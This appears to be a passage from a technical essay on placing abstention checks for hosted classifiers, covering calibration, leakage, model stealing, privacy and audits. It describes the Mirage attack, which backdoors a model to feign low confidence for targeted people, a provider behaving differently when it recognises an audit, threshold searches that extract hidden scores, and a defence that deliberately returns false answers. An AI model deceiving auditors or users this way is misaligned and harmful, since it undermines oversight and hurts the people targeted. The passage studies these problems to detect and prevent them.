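| Caller's software | The returned scores | Caller | Nothing beyond those scores, which may already be a lot | Labelled cases to set the threshold | The provider truncates the scores or changes the model |
| Provider's system, fixed threshold | Logits and features | Provider | At most one bit per query, besides the answer | Development by the provider | The threshold doesn't suit the customer |
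| Provider's system, caller's threshold | Logits and features | Caller | The hidden score, if the caller can vary the threshold freely | Limits and logging | The score changes while the threshold stays the same |
| Caller's hardware | Everything | Caller | The whole model with open weights; only decisions from a sealed environment | Hardware and staff | Old versions stay in use, or someone breaks the seal |
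| Separate detector | The input only | Whoever runs it | Nothing about the model's scores | A second model and example data | It misses ordinary-looking inputs that the model gets wrong |

### Checks in the caller's software

A caller who receives scores can use them for purposes the provider didn't plan for. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, a commercial product that scores each chest X-ray from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities. The manufacturer's default threshold is for finding abnormalities, but the researchers wanted to find normal images. They defined a normality score as 100 minus the highest abnormality score and tested a more conservative threshold alongside the default.

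A caller can also run a model of its own. *Adapting in the Dark*, by Zhang and colleagues, mixes the provider's probabilities with those of a small public image model on the caller's computer. It then adjusts the input image to lower the entropy of the mixture, which also pushes the two models towards agreement. On artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, this raised accuracy from 55.5% to 62.6% with one call to the provider per image. On the Clarifai service, it raised accuracy by 5.2 points for $0.40, while a method that queried the service repeatedly cost more than $100 for a similar gain.

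The disagreement between the two models could also serve as an abstention score, since it is the mutual information of a two-member ensemble. But Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy, not abstention, and many disagreements would probably come from the small local model's own errors. Adjusting inputs can also make any confidence threshold unreliable. When they adjusted inputs to lower entropy through repeated queries, without a local model, accuracy on low-contrast images fell from 32.6% to as little as 4.1%, because the method learned to produce confident wrong answers.

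### Checks in the provider's system

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* shows how a fixed threshold can limit a customer. The hospital's chest X-ray software, hChestXR, scores each of eight findings from 1 to 100, and its manufacturer counts scores above 50 as positive. The researchers couldn't access scores of 50 or below, so they couldn't test calibration or other thresholds. A customer in that position could raise the threshold, but couldn't lower it to make the software more sensitive.

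Gemini's content filters detect harmful text rather than wrong answers, but their mix of fixed and adjustable thresholds would also work for abstention. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, customers can't adjust the filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. For four other categories, such as harassment, they can block content rated low and above, medium and above, or high only. Google doesn't change these adjustable filters for a released model version but may change them for the next, so customers have to retest their settings with each new model.

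Amazon Web Services offers a check that can catch some confident errors by scoring whether a language model's answer follows from a source document and whether it addresses the question (*Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*). If the document names the capitals of the UK and Japan and a user asks for the capital of Japan, "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score and "The capital of UK is London" gets a low relevance score. The customer sets a minimum between 0 and 0.99 for each score and chooses whether the service blocks answers that fall below a minimum or only reports them.

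This check has two versions, Classic and Standard, which can give the same answer different scores, so AWS tells customers to test their thresholds on their own data before switching. A settings update that doesn't name a version resets the check to Classic, so a customer can also switch by accident and apply the old threshold to different scores. With streaming, a user may have read an irrelevant answer before the check marks it.

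### Checks on the caller's hardware or on the input

With open weights, the caller can compute every score described so far, including those computed from features, and no provider update can change the scores without notice. But the provider gives up all protection against copying, and anyone can use full-precision outputs to test whether a record was in the training data. Running a large model also requires expensive hardware.

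A sealed environment, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner can't read. In principle, the provider could send encrypted weights that can be decrypted only there, and the caller could keep its data on its own premises. The sealed software could run the full check and release only decisions. It would also have to enforce its own limits on queries and threshold changes, because the provider may not see the traffic. Researchers have broken these protections through side channels such as timing and power use, so a provider can't rely on them completely.

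A detector that reads only the input can run anywhere. The *DetectLabels* reference page for AWS's image-recognition service lists sharpness, brightness and contrast scores that a caller could use to reject blurred or dark photographs. In medicine, the name of the scanner may be as useful. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* notes that most studies test one algorithm at one site on one vendor's device, so a hospital could send images from untested devices straight to a radiologist.

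An input detector also avoids part of the objection by Li and colleagues, because it doesn't depend on the features the classifier learned. It can flag a dog as neither a cat nor a truck even if those features don't separate dogs from cats and trucks. But it has no information about which ordinary images the classifier gets wrong, so it can supplement a confidence score but not replace one.

### Why one threshold doesn't suit every customer

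Suppose a provider abstains whenever its top probability is below 0.9. Under Chow's rule, this suits a customer for whom an error costs as much as ten reviews. A photo archive for which an error costs two reviews should accept anything above 0.5, so the provider's threshold makes the archive review many cases unnecessarily. A clinic for which an error costs 50 reviews should accept only cases above 0.98. If the clinic accepts a case at 0.9, its expected cost is five reviews, whereas reviewing the case would cost one.

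Even if errors are equally serious everywhere, a shared threshold can fail because customers' data differ. Suppose the provider calibrated its probabilities on a set of images, half of which showed a disease, but only 5% of one customer's images show it. If diseased images look the same in both places, and so do healthy ones, a score of 0.9 for "disease" means a 32% chance of disease at the customer's site. A score of 0.9 for "healthy" means a 99.4% chance that the patient is healthy. The provider's threshold is therefore far too lax for "disease" and too strict for "healthy".

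*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a case of this kind of problem. On 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, Google's system found more cancers than the first human reader, with a sensitivity of 54.1% against 43.7%. When the researchers ran it live on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, the incoming data differed enough from the past mammograms that they had to recalibrate the threshold.

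Calibrating for each customer deals with both problems. The customer sends labelled cases typical of its own work, and the provider runs them through the model at full precision. The provider then finds the lowest threshold at which the upper bound on the error rate is within the customer's limit, and stores it with the account. The customer never needs to see a score. The main drawback is the number of labelled cases required. A single check at 95% confidence needs at least 299 error-free answers to support a 1% limit, about five times as many as for a 5% limit.

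A customer that doesn't want to share its labels can ask for accept-or-abstain decisions at 20 thresholds on the same cases and calculate the error rates itself. These decisions reveal at most 4.4 bits per case. For image models that customers train themselves, AWS already ties the confidence setting to thresholds created during training.

Any calibration can go out of date, and reviewing only the abstained cases won't reveal this, because the new errors may be among the accepted ones. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* page describes sending predictions to human reviewers when they fall below a threshold or as a random sample. The random sample catches confident errors. According to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*, the service that handles this review, Amazon Augmented AI, closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

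### What the decision leaks

An accept-or-abstain decision carries at most one bit, and less if one outcome is rare. If a system abstains on 10% of inputs, a decision carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% it carries 0.08. A top probability reported to three decimals can carry almost ten bits. Repeating a query adds no information if the threshold is fixed and the model gives the same output each time.

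An attacker can learn more from small changes to the input when the service abstains. In the yes/no classifier with p = 1/(1 + exp(−(wx + β))), labels alone can't distinguish w = 2 and β = −1 from w = 20 and β = −10. Suppose the service abstains unless one answer has a probability of at least 0.9. It then answers "yes" only when wx + β is at least ln 9, or 2.197, which starts at x = 1.60 for the first model and x = 0.61 for the second. An attacker who knows the threshold can find this point by repeatedly halving an interval, which gives the second equation needed to solve for w and β.

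If the attacker doesn't know the threshold, the second equation contains a new unknown, and in this simple model the attacker is no better off than with labels alone. This is another reason for the provider to do the calibration. The customer can specify an error limit without learning the resulting threshold.

A caller who can change the threshold on every query can learn much more about the hidden score. Suppose the score is 0.83. The answer passes at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, fails at 0.875, and passes at 0.8125, so after four calls the caller knows the score is between 0.8125 and 0.875. Each further call halves the range, and after 20 calls the caller knows the score to within a millionth. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 41 probabilities to copy a two-class linear model. Recovering them this way would take about 820 calls, less than half as many as their attack needed with labels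 alone.

Offering only a few threshold settings limits how much callers can learn about a score. Gemini's three blocking levels divide the scale into four ranges, so even unlimited calls would reveal at most two bits per score. If callers can set thresholds in steps of 0.01, they need only seven calls to find which hundredth the score falls in.

How the customer sets the threshold also matters. AWS's grounding check stores it in the customer's configuration, so each step of a search over thresholds requires a configuration change that the provider can log and limit. The AWS image-labelling service accepts a new minimum confidence, from 0 to 100, with every request. This reveals no extra information, because the service already returns the confidence of every label above the minimum.

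Other parts of the response can undo the protection. In Google Cloud's example of a blocked answer, the response omits the text but gives a probability score for each harm category to eight decimal places, although the same page says these scores have only one.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, note that monitoring each user requires the provider to keep past queries, and that it fails when several users cooperate or when an attacker's queries don't resemble one another. An attacker searching for one hidden score is easier to spot, because they keep the input the same while changing the threshold. The simplest defence against this is to fix the threshold for a week or a month at a time.

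### Abstaining under differential privacy

Confidence decisions can also help an attacker find out who was in the training data. Differential privacy limits this whatever the interface returns. A training procedure M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1, including a person's record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. The factor is about 20 with ε = 3 and about 1,100 with ε = 7. The usual training method caps the effect of each example on each training step and adds random noise.

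*Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) examines how differentially private training affects abstention. Any calculation on a private model's outputs uses no extra privacy budget if it doesn't go back to the training data, so computing the MSP uses none. Comparing checkpoints uses none either, because the guarantee covers the whole training run. A deep ensemble does use more, because every member trains on the same records. With five members and a total budget of ε, each member gets only about ε/√5, which is 1.3 for a total of 3. Giving each member a separate part of the data avoids splitting the budget, but the resulting ensembles did even worse.

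By the same reasoning, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores probably add privacy loss too, because both use training features directly. The guarantee also doesn't cover the labelled cases used to set a threshold, unless they were part of the private training. That matters little if each customer sets the threshold with its own cases and only that customer sees the decisions.

The table shows the share of cases a private model could answer while matching an ordinary model's accuracy on all cases.

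| Images | Score | ε = 7 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MSP | 83% | 80% | 65% |
| | Deep ensemble | 75% | 75% | 61% |
| | Checkpoints | 86% | 84% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | MSP | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| | Deep ensemble | 22% | 9% | 0% |
| | Checkpoints | 26% | 20% | 4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | MSP | 74% | 67% | 49% |
| | Deep ensemble | 69% | 62% | 22% |
| | Checkpoints | 78% | 72% | 59% |
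| GTSRB (traffic signs) | MSP | 90% | 71% | 13% |
| | Deep ensemble | 93% | 57% | 10% |
| | Checkpoints | 93% | 83% | 30% |

Checkpoints were best or tied for best among the methods tested in 11 of the 12 columns of results. But the share of cases that abstention had to send elsewhere to recover the lost accuracy depended heavily on the task. With ε = 3, it was 28% on house numbers and 80% on CIFAR-10.

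Rabanser and colleagues also argue that privacy harms the ranking of answers as well as their accuracy. They made a dataset with 1,000 points of one class and a single distant point of another. All three private models misclassified the distant point, and their confidence in the wrong answer rose with the strength of the privacy. This happens because a private model can't learn a pattern that appears in only one record. This implies that a private medical model would make confident errors on rare conditions, and a threshold wouldn't catch them.

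Their main measure of ranking quality is less convincing because it also depends on accuracy. It is the area between the achieved accuracy-coverage curve and the best possible curve for a model of the same accuracy. For checkpoints on CIFAR-10, this area rose from 0.009 without privacy to 0.152 with ε = 1. But a random ranking scores about 0.05 if the model is right 95% of the time and 0.35 if it is right half the time, so part of the increase comes from lower accuracy.

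### Wrong answers for suspected copiers

A provider that detects an unfamiliar input can abstain, or it can use the detection to defend against people trying to copy its model. Copiers often lack data like the provider's, so they send whatever images they have, such as photographs of cats to a classifier of dog breeds. Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, Adaptive Misinformation, treats such queries as malicious and deliberately returns wrong answers, so that the copy is trained on bad labels.

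The defence uses two models, the real one f and a second one f̂ trained to give the correct class a low probability. The caller receives a mixture:

y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), with α = 1/(1 + exp(1000 (p₁ − τ)))

Here p₁ is the real model's top probability and τ is the threshold. The factor of 1,000 makes the switch abrupt. If τ is 0.9, an input with a top probability of 0.905 gets 99.3% of its answer from the real model, and an input with a top probability of 0.895 gets 99.3% from the misleading model.

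Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence against an attacker with 50,000 images from a different dataset, and against one who altered a small set of genuine examples. They report that it cut the accuracy of the attacker's copy by up to 40% while lowering the provider's own accuracy by less than 0.5%. In their most striking comparison, on a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, the copy reached 14.3% accuracy, against 63.6% under an earlier defence that distorts every answer. Both defences were set so that the provider's own accuracy was about 91%, compared with 98.2% for the undefended classifier, so honest users lost about seven points of accuracy on ordinary flower photographs.

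The accuracy figures cover only images like the training data, so they leave out honest users with unusual inputs. The detector can't distinguish a hospital with a new scanner from someone trying to copy the model. A low top probability can also mean that a familiar image is ambiguous, so the defence gives wrong answers to some of the cases that most need a person's judgement. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest matching the confidence of the false answers to that of the real ones so that attackers can't tell them apart. Honest users then couldn't tell them apart either, even with a confidence threshold in their own software.

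Suppose a service receives 100,000 queries, of which 1,000 come from a copier, and the detector flags 90% of the copier's queries and 5% of everyone else's. If the service gives a false answer to every flagged query, it gives 900 to the copier and 4,950 to honest users, so honest users receive about 85% of the false answers.

The result is worse if copiers have better data. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object in *MISLEADER* that attackers can collect data similar to the broad public data on which providers now train large models. If the copier's queries in the example look as ordinary as everyone else's, the detector flags only 50 of them, and honest users receive 99% of the false answers.

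Their own defence uses three networks of different designs, trained to match the original model on its training data while making their outputs hard for a simulated copier to learn from. The service returns the average of their outputs to every user, without trying to tell copiers from customers. On CIFAR-10, this cut the accuracy of one type of copy from 87.4% to 40.7% when the attacker saw probabilities, and from 84.7% to 71.0% when the attacker saw only labels. The service's own accuracy rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5%.

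These results don't settle the objection, because those attackers sent millions of artificial images they had generated, 20 million in the test with probabilities. Cheng and colleagues also tested an attacker who had images similar to the training data, and report that their defence usually beat the others, often by more than five points. They measured accuracy but not whether the changed probabilities still rank right answers above wrong ones, so a customer who uses a confidence threshold would have to set it again.

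Open abstention seems the better policy for unfamiliar inputs. In the example, 4,950 honest users would learn that they need another opinion, and the copier would get 100 labels instead of 1,000. The copier could discard the refusals and train on the rest, so its copy would probably be better than one trained on false labels. But Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that an attacker who can recognise the real answers would still need far more queries, since the service answers so few of them truthfully. The same argument applies to a provider that abstains openly. They didn't compare the two policies, so we don't know how much extra protection false answers give. It would have to be large to justify them in medicine, where the harm from one false answer could far outweigh the benefit of making the copy slightly worse.

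### Choosing a placement for a chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 chest X-rays a day to a hosted classifier that labels each one normal or abnormal. The hospital wants the service to report clearly normal images without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes this for the UK, with clinicians still able to ask for a radiologist's review. The provider trained the model on patient records and returns only labels. The hospital considers one missed abnormality as bad as 100 reviews, so it wants at most 1% of the images reported as normal to be abnormal. Choosing where to run the check then takes six steps.

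1. List the errors that the check has to catch. Here they are abnormal images that look normal to the model, which call for a confidence score, and images of a kind that it wasn't trained on, such as side views or children's X-rays, which call for an input check as well.
2. Find out whether the interface returns the score. A label-only interface rules out a confidence check in the hospital's software. If it returned an unrounded probability, the hospital could set its own threshold and skip to step 5.
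3. Decide whether the data may leave the building. If not, the model has to run on the hospital's hardware, with open weights or in a sealed environment. Here the hospital's rules allow the transfer.
4. Decide whether the scores may leave the provider. Since the top probability gives a membership attack nearly everything it needs and the training records are medical, the check should run inside the provider's system and release only a decision.
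5. Calibrate the threshold on the customer's own cases, and repeat this for every site with different patients or scanners.
6. Fix the threshold between calibrations, log any change, and have people review a random sample of the accepted cases.

For step 5, the hospital sends 4,000 X-rays that its radiologists have already read. The provider chooses a threshold on half of them and checks it once on the other half. The service reports 800 of those 2,000 images as normal, and 3 of those 800 are abnormal. The observed error rate is 0.4% and the upper bound is 0.97%, just inside the limit. With four errors, the bound would be 1.1%, and the hospital would need a stricter threshold and new cases to test it on.

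The service can then report about 400 of the 1,000 daily images, which saves as many reviews. At the observed rate it would miss 1.5 abnormalities a day, a loss equivalent to 150 reviews. At the upper bound it would miss almost four, which would cancel nearly all of the saving. This estimate assumes that radiologists never miss an abnormality, so it understates the benefit somewhat.

The hospital itself uses information stored with each image to reject side views, children's X-rays and images from scanners that weren't in the calibration set. It also sends a random 5% of the accepted images, 20 a day, to a radiologist. The 300 images sent over 15 days should contain about one missed abnormality, or about nine if a change in patients or equipment has raised the error rate to 3%.

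If the provider offers only a fixed threshold, the hospital can run the same 2,000-image test on the service's decisions, and keep a radiologist reading every image if the bound is above 1%. It should also ask for a written commitment that the service abstains openly and never returns a deliberately wrong label. Without that commitment, an X-ray from a new scanner could be labeled "normal" because the provider's software misclassified the hospital's queries as an attempt to copy the model.

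## Testing an internal check that outsiders cannot see

An internal check returns an answer or an abstention and keeps its score and threshold inside the provider's system. Before release, the provider can run the same labelled cases through the full and restricted versions and compare the decisions on each. After release, a customer can send the service a private set of cases at intervals and see which it declines. Neither test rules out abuse, because a provider can train a model to give low confidence for chosen people without losing accuracy. Cryptographic proofs can expose such a model without revealing its weights, and take about an hour for a small lending model. But the proofs work only if the auditor's cases include the people affected, and they don't show that the threshold is fair.

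### The provider's test before release

Suppose a provider wants to replace a check that uses all the logits with one that uses rounded top-5 probabilities. It collects labelled familiar cases and a set of unfamiliar ones, and uses part of this data to choose a threshold for each version under the same risk limit. If it reused the old threshold, it couldn't tell whether worse results came from the lost information or from a badly placed threshold. The provider then runs the remaining cases through both versions. The table gives invented results for 2,000 familiar and 500 unfamiliar cases.

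| | Full version | Restricted version | Full version only | Restricted version only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases answered | 1,600 | 1,460 | 200 | 60 |
| Wrong answers to familiar cases | 60 | 55 | 14 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar cases answered | 100 | 130 | 15 | 45 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no results, uses only the last two columns, because cases that both versions treat alike give no evidence about which is better. If the versions are equally good, each case in those columns is equally likely to favor either one. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example in which a new method corrects eight of the old one's errors and adds one. If the two methods were equally good, nine such cases would split at least that unevenly 2 × (1 + 9)/512, or 3.9%, of the time.

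In the table, a split as uneven as 14 to 9 would occur by chance about 40% of the time, so there is no sign of a difference in errors. A split as uneven as 15 to 45 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The restricted version seems about as safe on familiar cases, but it sends 140 more familiar cases to people and lets through 30 more unfamiliar ones.

A test that shows no sign of a difference may also have been too small to detect one. According to *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), the smallest difference that a paired test finds 80% of the time is about 2.8 × √(d/n), where d is the share of cases on which the versions disagree and n is the number of cases. For the errors, d is 23/2,000, so the smallest such difference is about 0.67 percentage points, or 13 errors. The test would probably miss an increase of five errors. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*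 (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) advises operators to choose the size of such a comparison from the observed disagreement between the old and new models.

The provider should report these figures for each version:

- Coverage and selective risk at the chosen threshold, with the upper bound on the risk.
- Generalised risk, the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly. It is 3.0% for the full version here and 2.75% for the restricted one. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* recommends averaging this risk over all thresholds when comparing scores, because selective risk ignores the rejected cases.
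- The share of unfamiliar cases that the system answers.
- The number of cases on which the versions disagree, in each direction.
- The same figures for each site and each group of people.

If a check makes no errors on n accepted cases, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the upper bound on its error rate as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 5% for 95% confidence. For 300 accepted cases, the bound is just under 1%. The rule of three, a shortcut from drug safety, gives about the same result with 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 accepted cases come from one group, the bound for that group is 9.5%. If a group makes up a tenth of the data and the check accepts 60% of its cases, getting 300 accepted cases from that group takes 5,000 labelled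 cases.

The provider should also plan for a few errors, since a check with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 cases.

### The caller's test

Suppose a hospital sends the same 500 X-rays to the service every week. At first the service abstains on 50. Some weeks later it abstains on 70, having declined 25 that it used to answer and answered 5 that it used to decline. If the service had not changed and its decisions only varied at random, a split as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about three times in 10,000. The hospital should store each decision as well as the weekly rate, because comparing 10% with 14% as if they came from different X-rays would give only a borderline result.

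At a 5% false-alarm rate, weekly tests would also give the hospital two or three false alarms a year from a service that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by accumulating evidence over successive tests. Its Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts to a language model every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. When the evidence passes a limit, the monitor logs a change and takes the latest answers as the new baseline. In trials with hourly tests, it detected a new model family, a new version, new serving software and lower numerical precision at the next test, but it took 18 tests to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

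A cheaper method is to search for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable, so that a tiny change in the weights makes the model choose the same one every time. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days, and found lasting changes at eight. One host, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. In a larger survey, they couldn't find such prompts for about a fifth of the endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues had already shown that one input token and one output token are enough to detect changes when the interface returns log-probabilities.

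These methods detect a new model but not a new abstention threshold, which only affects which cases the service declines. The hospital therefore needs borderline X-rays in its test set. It can make them by blurring an image step by step until the service abstains, then keeping the versions just before and after that point. But the provider may mistake these queries for an attempt to copy the model, and asking permission first would reveal the test set.

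| What the hospital observes | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Only borderline X-rays in the set switch between answer and abstention | A new threshold, or a small change to the model |
| Labels change on clear X-rays too | A new model |
| The set gives the same results, but more daily X-rays end in abstention | Different patients or scanners, or a provider that recognises the set |
| Abstentions rise for one group only | Confidence has fallen for that group, or the group's images have changed |
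| Results differ between two tests on the same day | Unstable serving hardware or software |

A change in hardware can look like a deliberate change. Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at one host, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. At another host, nearly every test showed a change.

Secrecy matters because a provider that recognises a test can behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam adverts, then deleted the adverts those searches returned. They calculate that, in a test of 400 people split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide one percentage point of the gap between the groups' rates by changing two decisions.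 The same arithmetic applies to loan rates and abstention rates.

An auditor can include cases whose normal result it already knows, perhaps from an ordinary account. If the provider changes m of n decisions and can't recognise the known cases, an auditor using k of them will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − m/n)^k. With 20 known cases, the auditor would catch a provider that changed 2 of 400 decisions 9.5% of the time, and one that changed 40 of them 88% of the time. Godinot and colleagues therefore make the provider answer a much larger set, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method to read some of the answers without revealing which. The provider then has to falsify many more answers to hide the same gap. A customer without this protocol can mix its test cases with everyday traffic and replace some each time.

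### Abstention rates by group

A customer or regulator should also compare how often the service abstains for different groups. In *VISTA* (2026), Phi-3.5-Vision, a model that answers questions about images, refused to answer for 64.7% of photographs of Asian people and 49.1% of those of Middle Eastern people. Four of the six models refused at most 2.2% for any group. The refusals were mainly on principle rather than from low confidence, but a caller who sees only the refusal can't tell the difference. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a chi-square test to check whether such differences are larger than expected by chance. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between abstention rates of 10% and 15% requires about 680 cases per group.

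A gap between groups can arise without intent. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found on five image and text datasets that abstention can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gaps between groups, and that accuracy for some groups even fell as the model abstained more. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) describe how a gap could arise in lending. Past discrimination leaves some applicants with thin credit records, so the model is less sure about them, and a threshold that looks neutral sends more of them to slower manual review. They argue that this can amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They prefer to show the reviewer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, though they aren't sure that this improves decisions.

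### Mirage

A provider can also create the uncertainty on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but fears that a regulator would notice refusals. The lender makes its model report low confidence for these applicants and sends them through complicated reviews until they give up, so the regulator sees few refusals and a system that looks cautious.

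The Mirage attack fine-tunes an ordinary model with two training goals. The model learns the correct label for most inputs, but for targeted inputs it learns to match a nearly flat set of probabilities. With C classes, the correct class gets ε + (1 − ε)/C and each of the others gets (1 − ε)/C. In a yes/no task with ε = 0.2, the correct answer gets 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. The model still gives the right label, so it stays accurate, but it abstains on the targeted inputs if the confidence threshold is above 0.6.

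The table gives results on four datasets, with calibration errors in percentage points. The last column gives the error only for cases at the confidence level that Mirage targets.

| Task | Targeted inputs | Accuracy on them, before / after | Overall calibration error, before / after | Error at the targeted level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 93.6% / 93.7% | 0.9 / 2.9 | 11.4 |
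| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 76.3% / 76.3% | 1.1 / 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 61.7% / 61.8% | 6.7 / 17.3 | 32.9 |
| Type of object (CIFAR-100) | Willow trees | 92.0% / 92.2% | 6.6 / 18.2 | 58.5 |

An accuracy audit would find nothing in any of these cases, but the attacker faces a trade-off in choosing ε. At ε = 0 the probabilities are flat, and accuracy on willows fell to 6%, which the audit would catch. At ε = 0.8 the attack on photographs was much harder to detect, but the confidence scores of white men overlapped those of everyone else by 91%, so a threshold could hardly separate them.

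### Confidential Guardian

Mirage can be detected because the people it targets get low confidence even though their labels are mostly correct. The remedy is to measure calibration on a reference dataset and make the provider prove the result with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The procedure has five steps.

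1. The auditor supplies labelled reference cases and sets a tolerance for the calibration error.
2. The provider commits to its model. It holds each hidden value x with a tag equal to K + Δx, and the auditor holds K and Δ. If x is 5, K is 7 and Δ is 3, the tag is 22. To pass off 6 as the value, the provider would need the tag 25, which it can't work out without knowing Δ. The real protocol uses very large numbers, so guessing is hopeless.
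3. For each reference case, the provider proves that the reported probabilities came from the committed model.
4. The provider sorts the cases into bins by confidence and adds up the confidence and the number of correct labels in each bin, all in hidden form.
5. The provider proves whether the gap between average confidence and accuracy is within the tolerance in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

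Step 3 alone wouldn't catch Mirage, because the model itself produces the low confidence. Rabanser and colleagues prove that a provider can always add neurons to a standard network that change its scores only in a chosen region. Proofs about training don't yet solve this problem either. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a training audit of a 13-billion-parameter model in 131 seconds, but such an audit certifies the finished model's performance on chosen inputs, not the training goals that produced it.

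On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model and 0.73 seconds for the income model. At those rates, the 9,000 loan cases would take about an hour and the 9,769 income cases about two. For the age model, the estimate is 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of data per photograph, or about 18 days and 6 terabytes for 4,741 photographs.

Proofs for language models have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list a system from the company Attestable that proves the output of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 53 tokens per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, a thousand 200-token answers take about an hour. The lightweight method in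 the first paper needs only milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the model's weights, which a provider worried about copying may not accept.

### What a passed audit leaves open

The scheme assumes that the reference set includes the targeted people. As Rabanser and colleagues removed them from the set, detection got steadily worse, and only slight underconfidence remained once none were left. An auditor who doesn't know whom a lender might target needs a reference set that covers many combinations of age, income and loan type. Some labels are also missing in lending, because nobody knows whether an applicant who never got a loan would have repaid it.

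The tolerance is hard to set. Rabanser and colleagues suggest an overall calibration error of 1 to 3 points might be acceptable. With a 3-point limit, both tampered models of tabular data would pass and both untampered image models would fail. Testing each bin separately, as the protocol does, catches the tampering, but small bins are noisy. In a bin of 50 cases at 70% confidence, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by 6 or 7 points, so a 3-point limit would flag many honest providers.

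Each bin also pools all applicants, so a dishonest provider can evade the test. Suppose 100 targeted applicants have a confidence of 0.6 and the model is right about 93 of them. The provider can take 300 cases where the model is right half the time and raise their confidence from 0.5 to 0.6. The bin then contains 243 correct labels out of 400, or 61%, close to its confidence of 0.6. Running the test separately for each group would expose this.

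A provider can pass a calibration test run separately on a group by making its model less informative about that group. Suppose 80% of the group's applicants repay, and the model gives every one of them a repayment probability of 0.8. The model is perfectly calibrated for the group, but a confidence threshold of 0.9 sends all of them to review. Unlike Mirage, this lowers accuracy for the group, so an auditor should compare accuracy and coverage as well as calibration.

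The proof does not cover the threshold, so a lender with a well-calibrated model can still set a threshold that sends nearly everyone to review, or use a stricter one for some applicants. *ZK-SenseLM* (2025), a system that interprets wireless signals, includes the threshold in its proof. A similar proof for a lender would show that it applied the threshold it declared, but not that the threshold was reasonable.

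The lender could also show the auditor one model and use another on customers. To rule that out, the lender would have to prove each live decision, or a random sample of them, against the same commitment. This takes under half a second per case, which is practical for a loan model. No proof covers what happens after an abstention, such as how long the review takes or how many documents the applicant has to send.

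### Records a provider should keep

An examiner can investigate those questions only if the provider has kept the evidence. Sadeghian and colleagues, who tested policies for updating models, couldn't tell afterwards when alerts had occurred because their logs left out the times. They also hadn't recorded which version of their code produced the main results. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a model that comes with its calibration data, results at a range of thresholds, stability checks and the commands to reproduce them. A provider needs similar records for each release and a log entry for every decision.

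| Record | What an examiner can find out |
|---|---|
| Time, model version, threshold and rounding rule | Whether a rise in abstentions followed a change |
| Full-precision score | Whether the case was borderline |
| Reason for abstaining: low confidence, unfamiliar input, blocked content or suspected copying | Whether the provider treated customers as attackers |
| The answer that the system withheld | How often the model would have been right, by group |
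| The reviewer's decision and the time it took | Whether abstention worked as a hidden refusal |
| Group membership, where the law allows it | Whether the burden fell unevenly |
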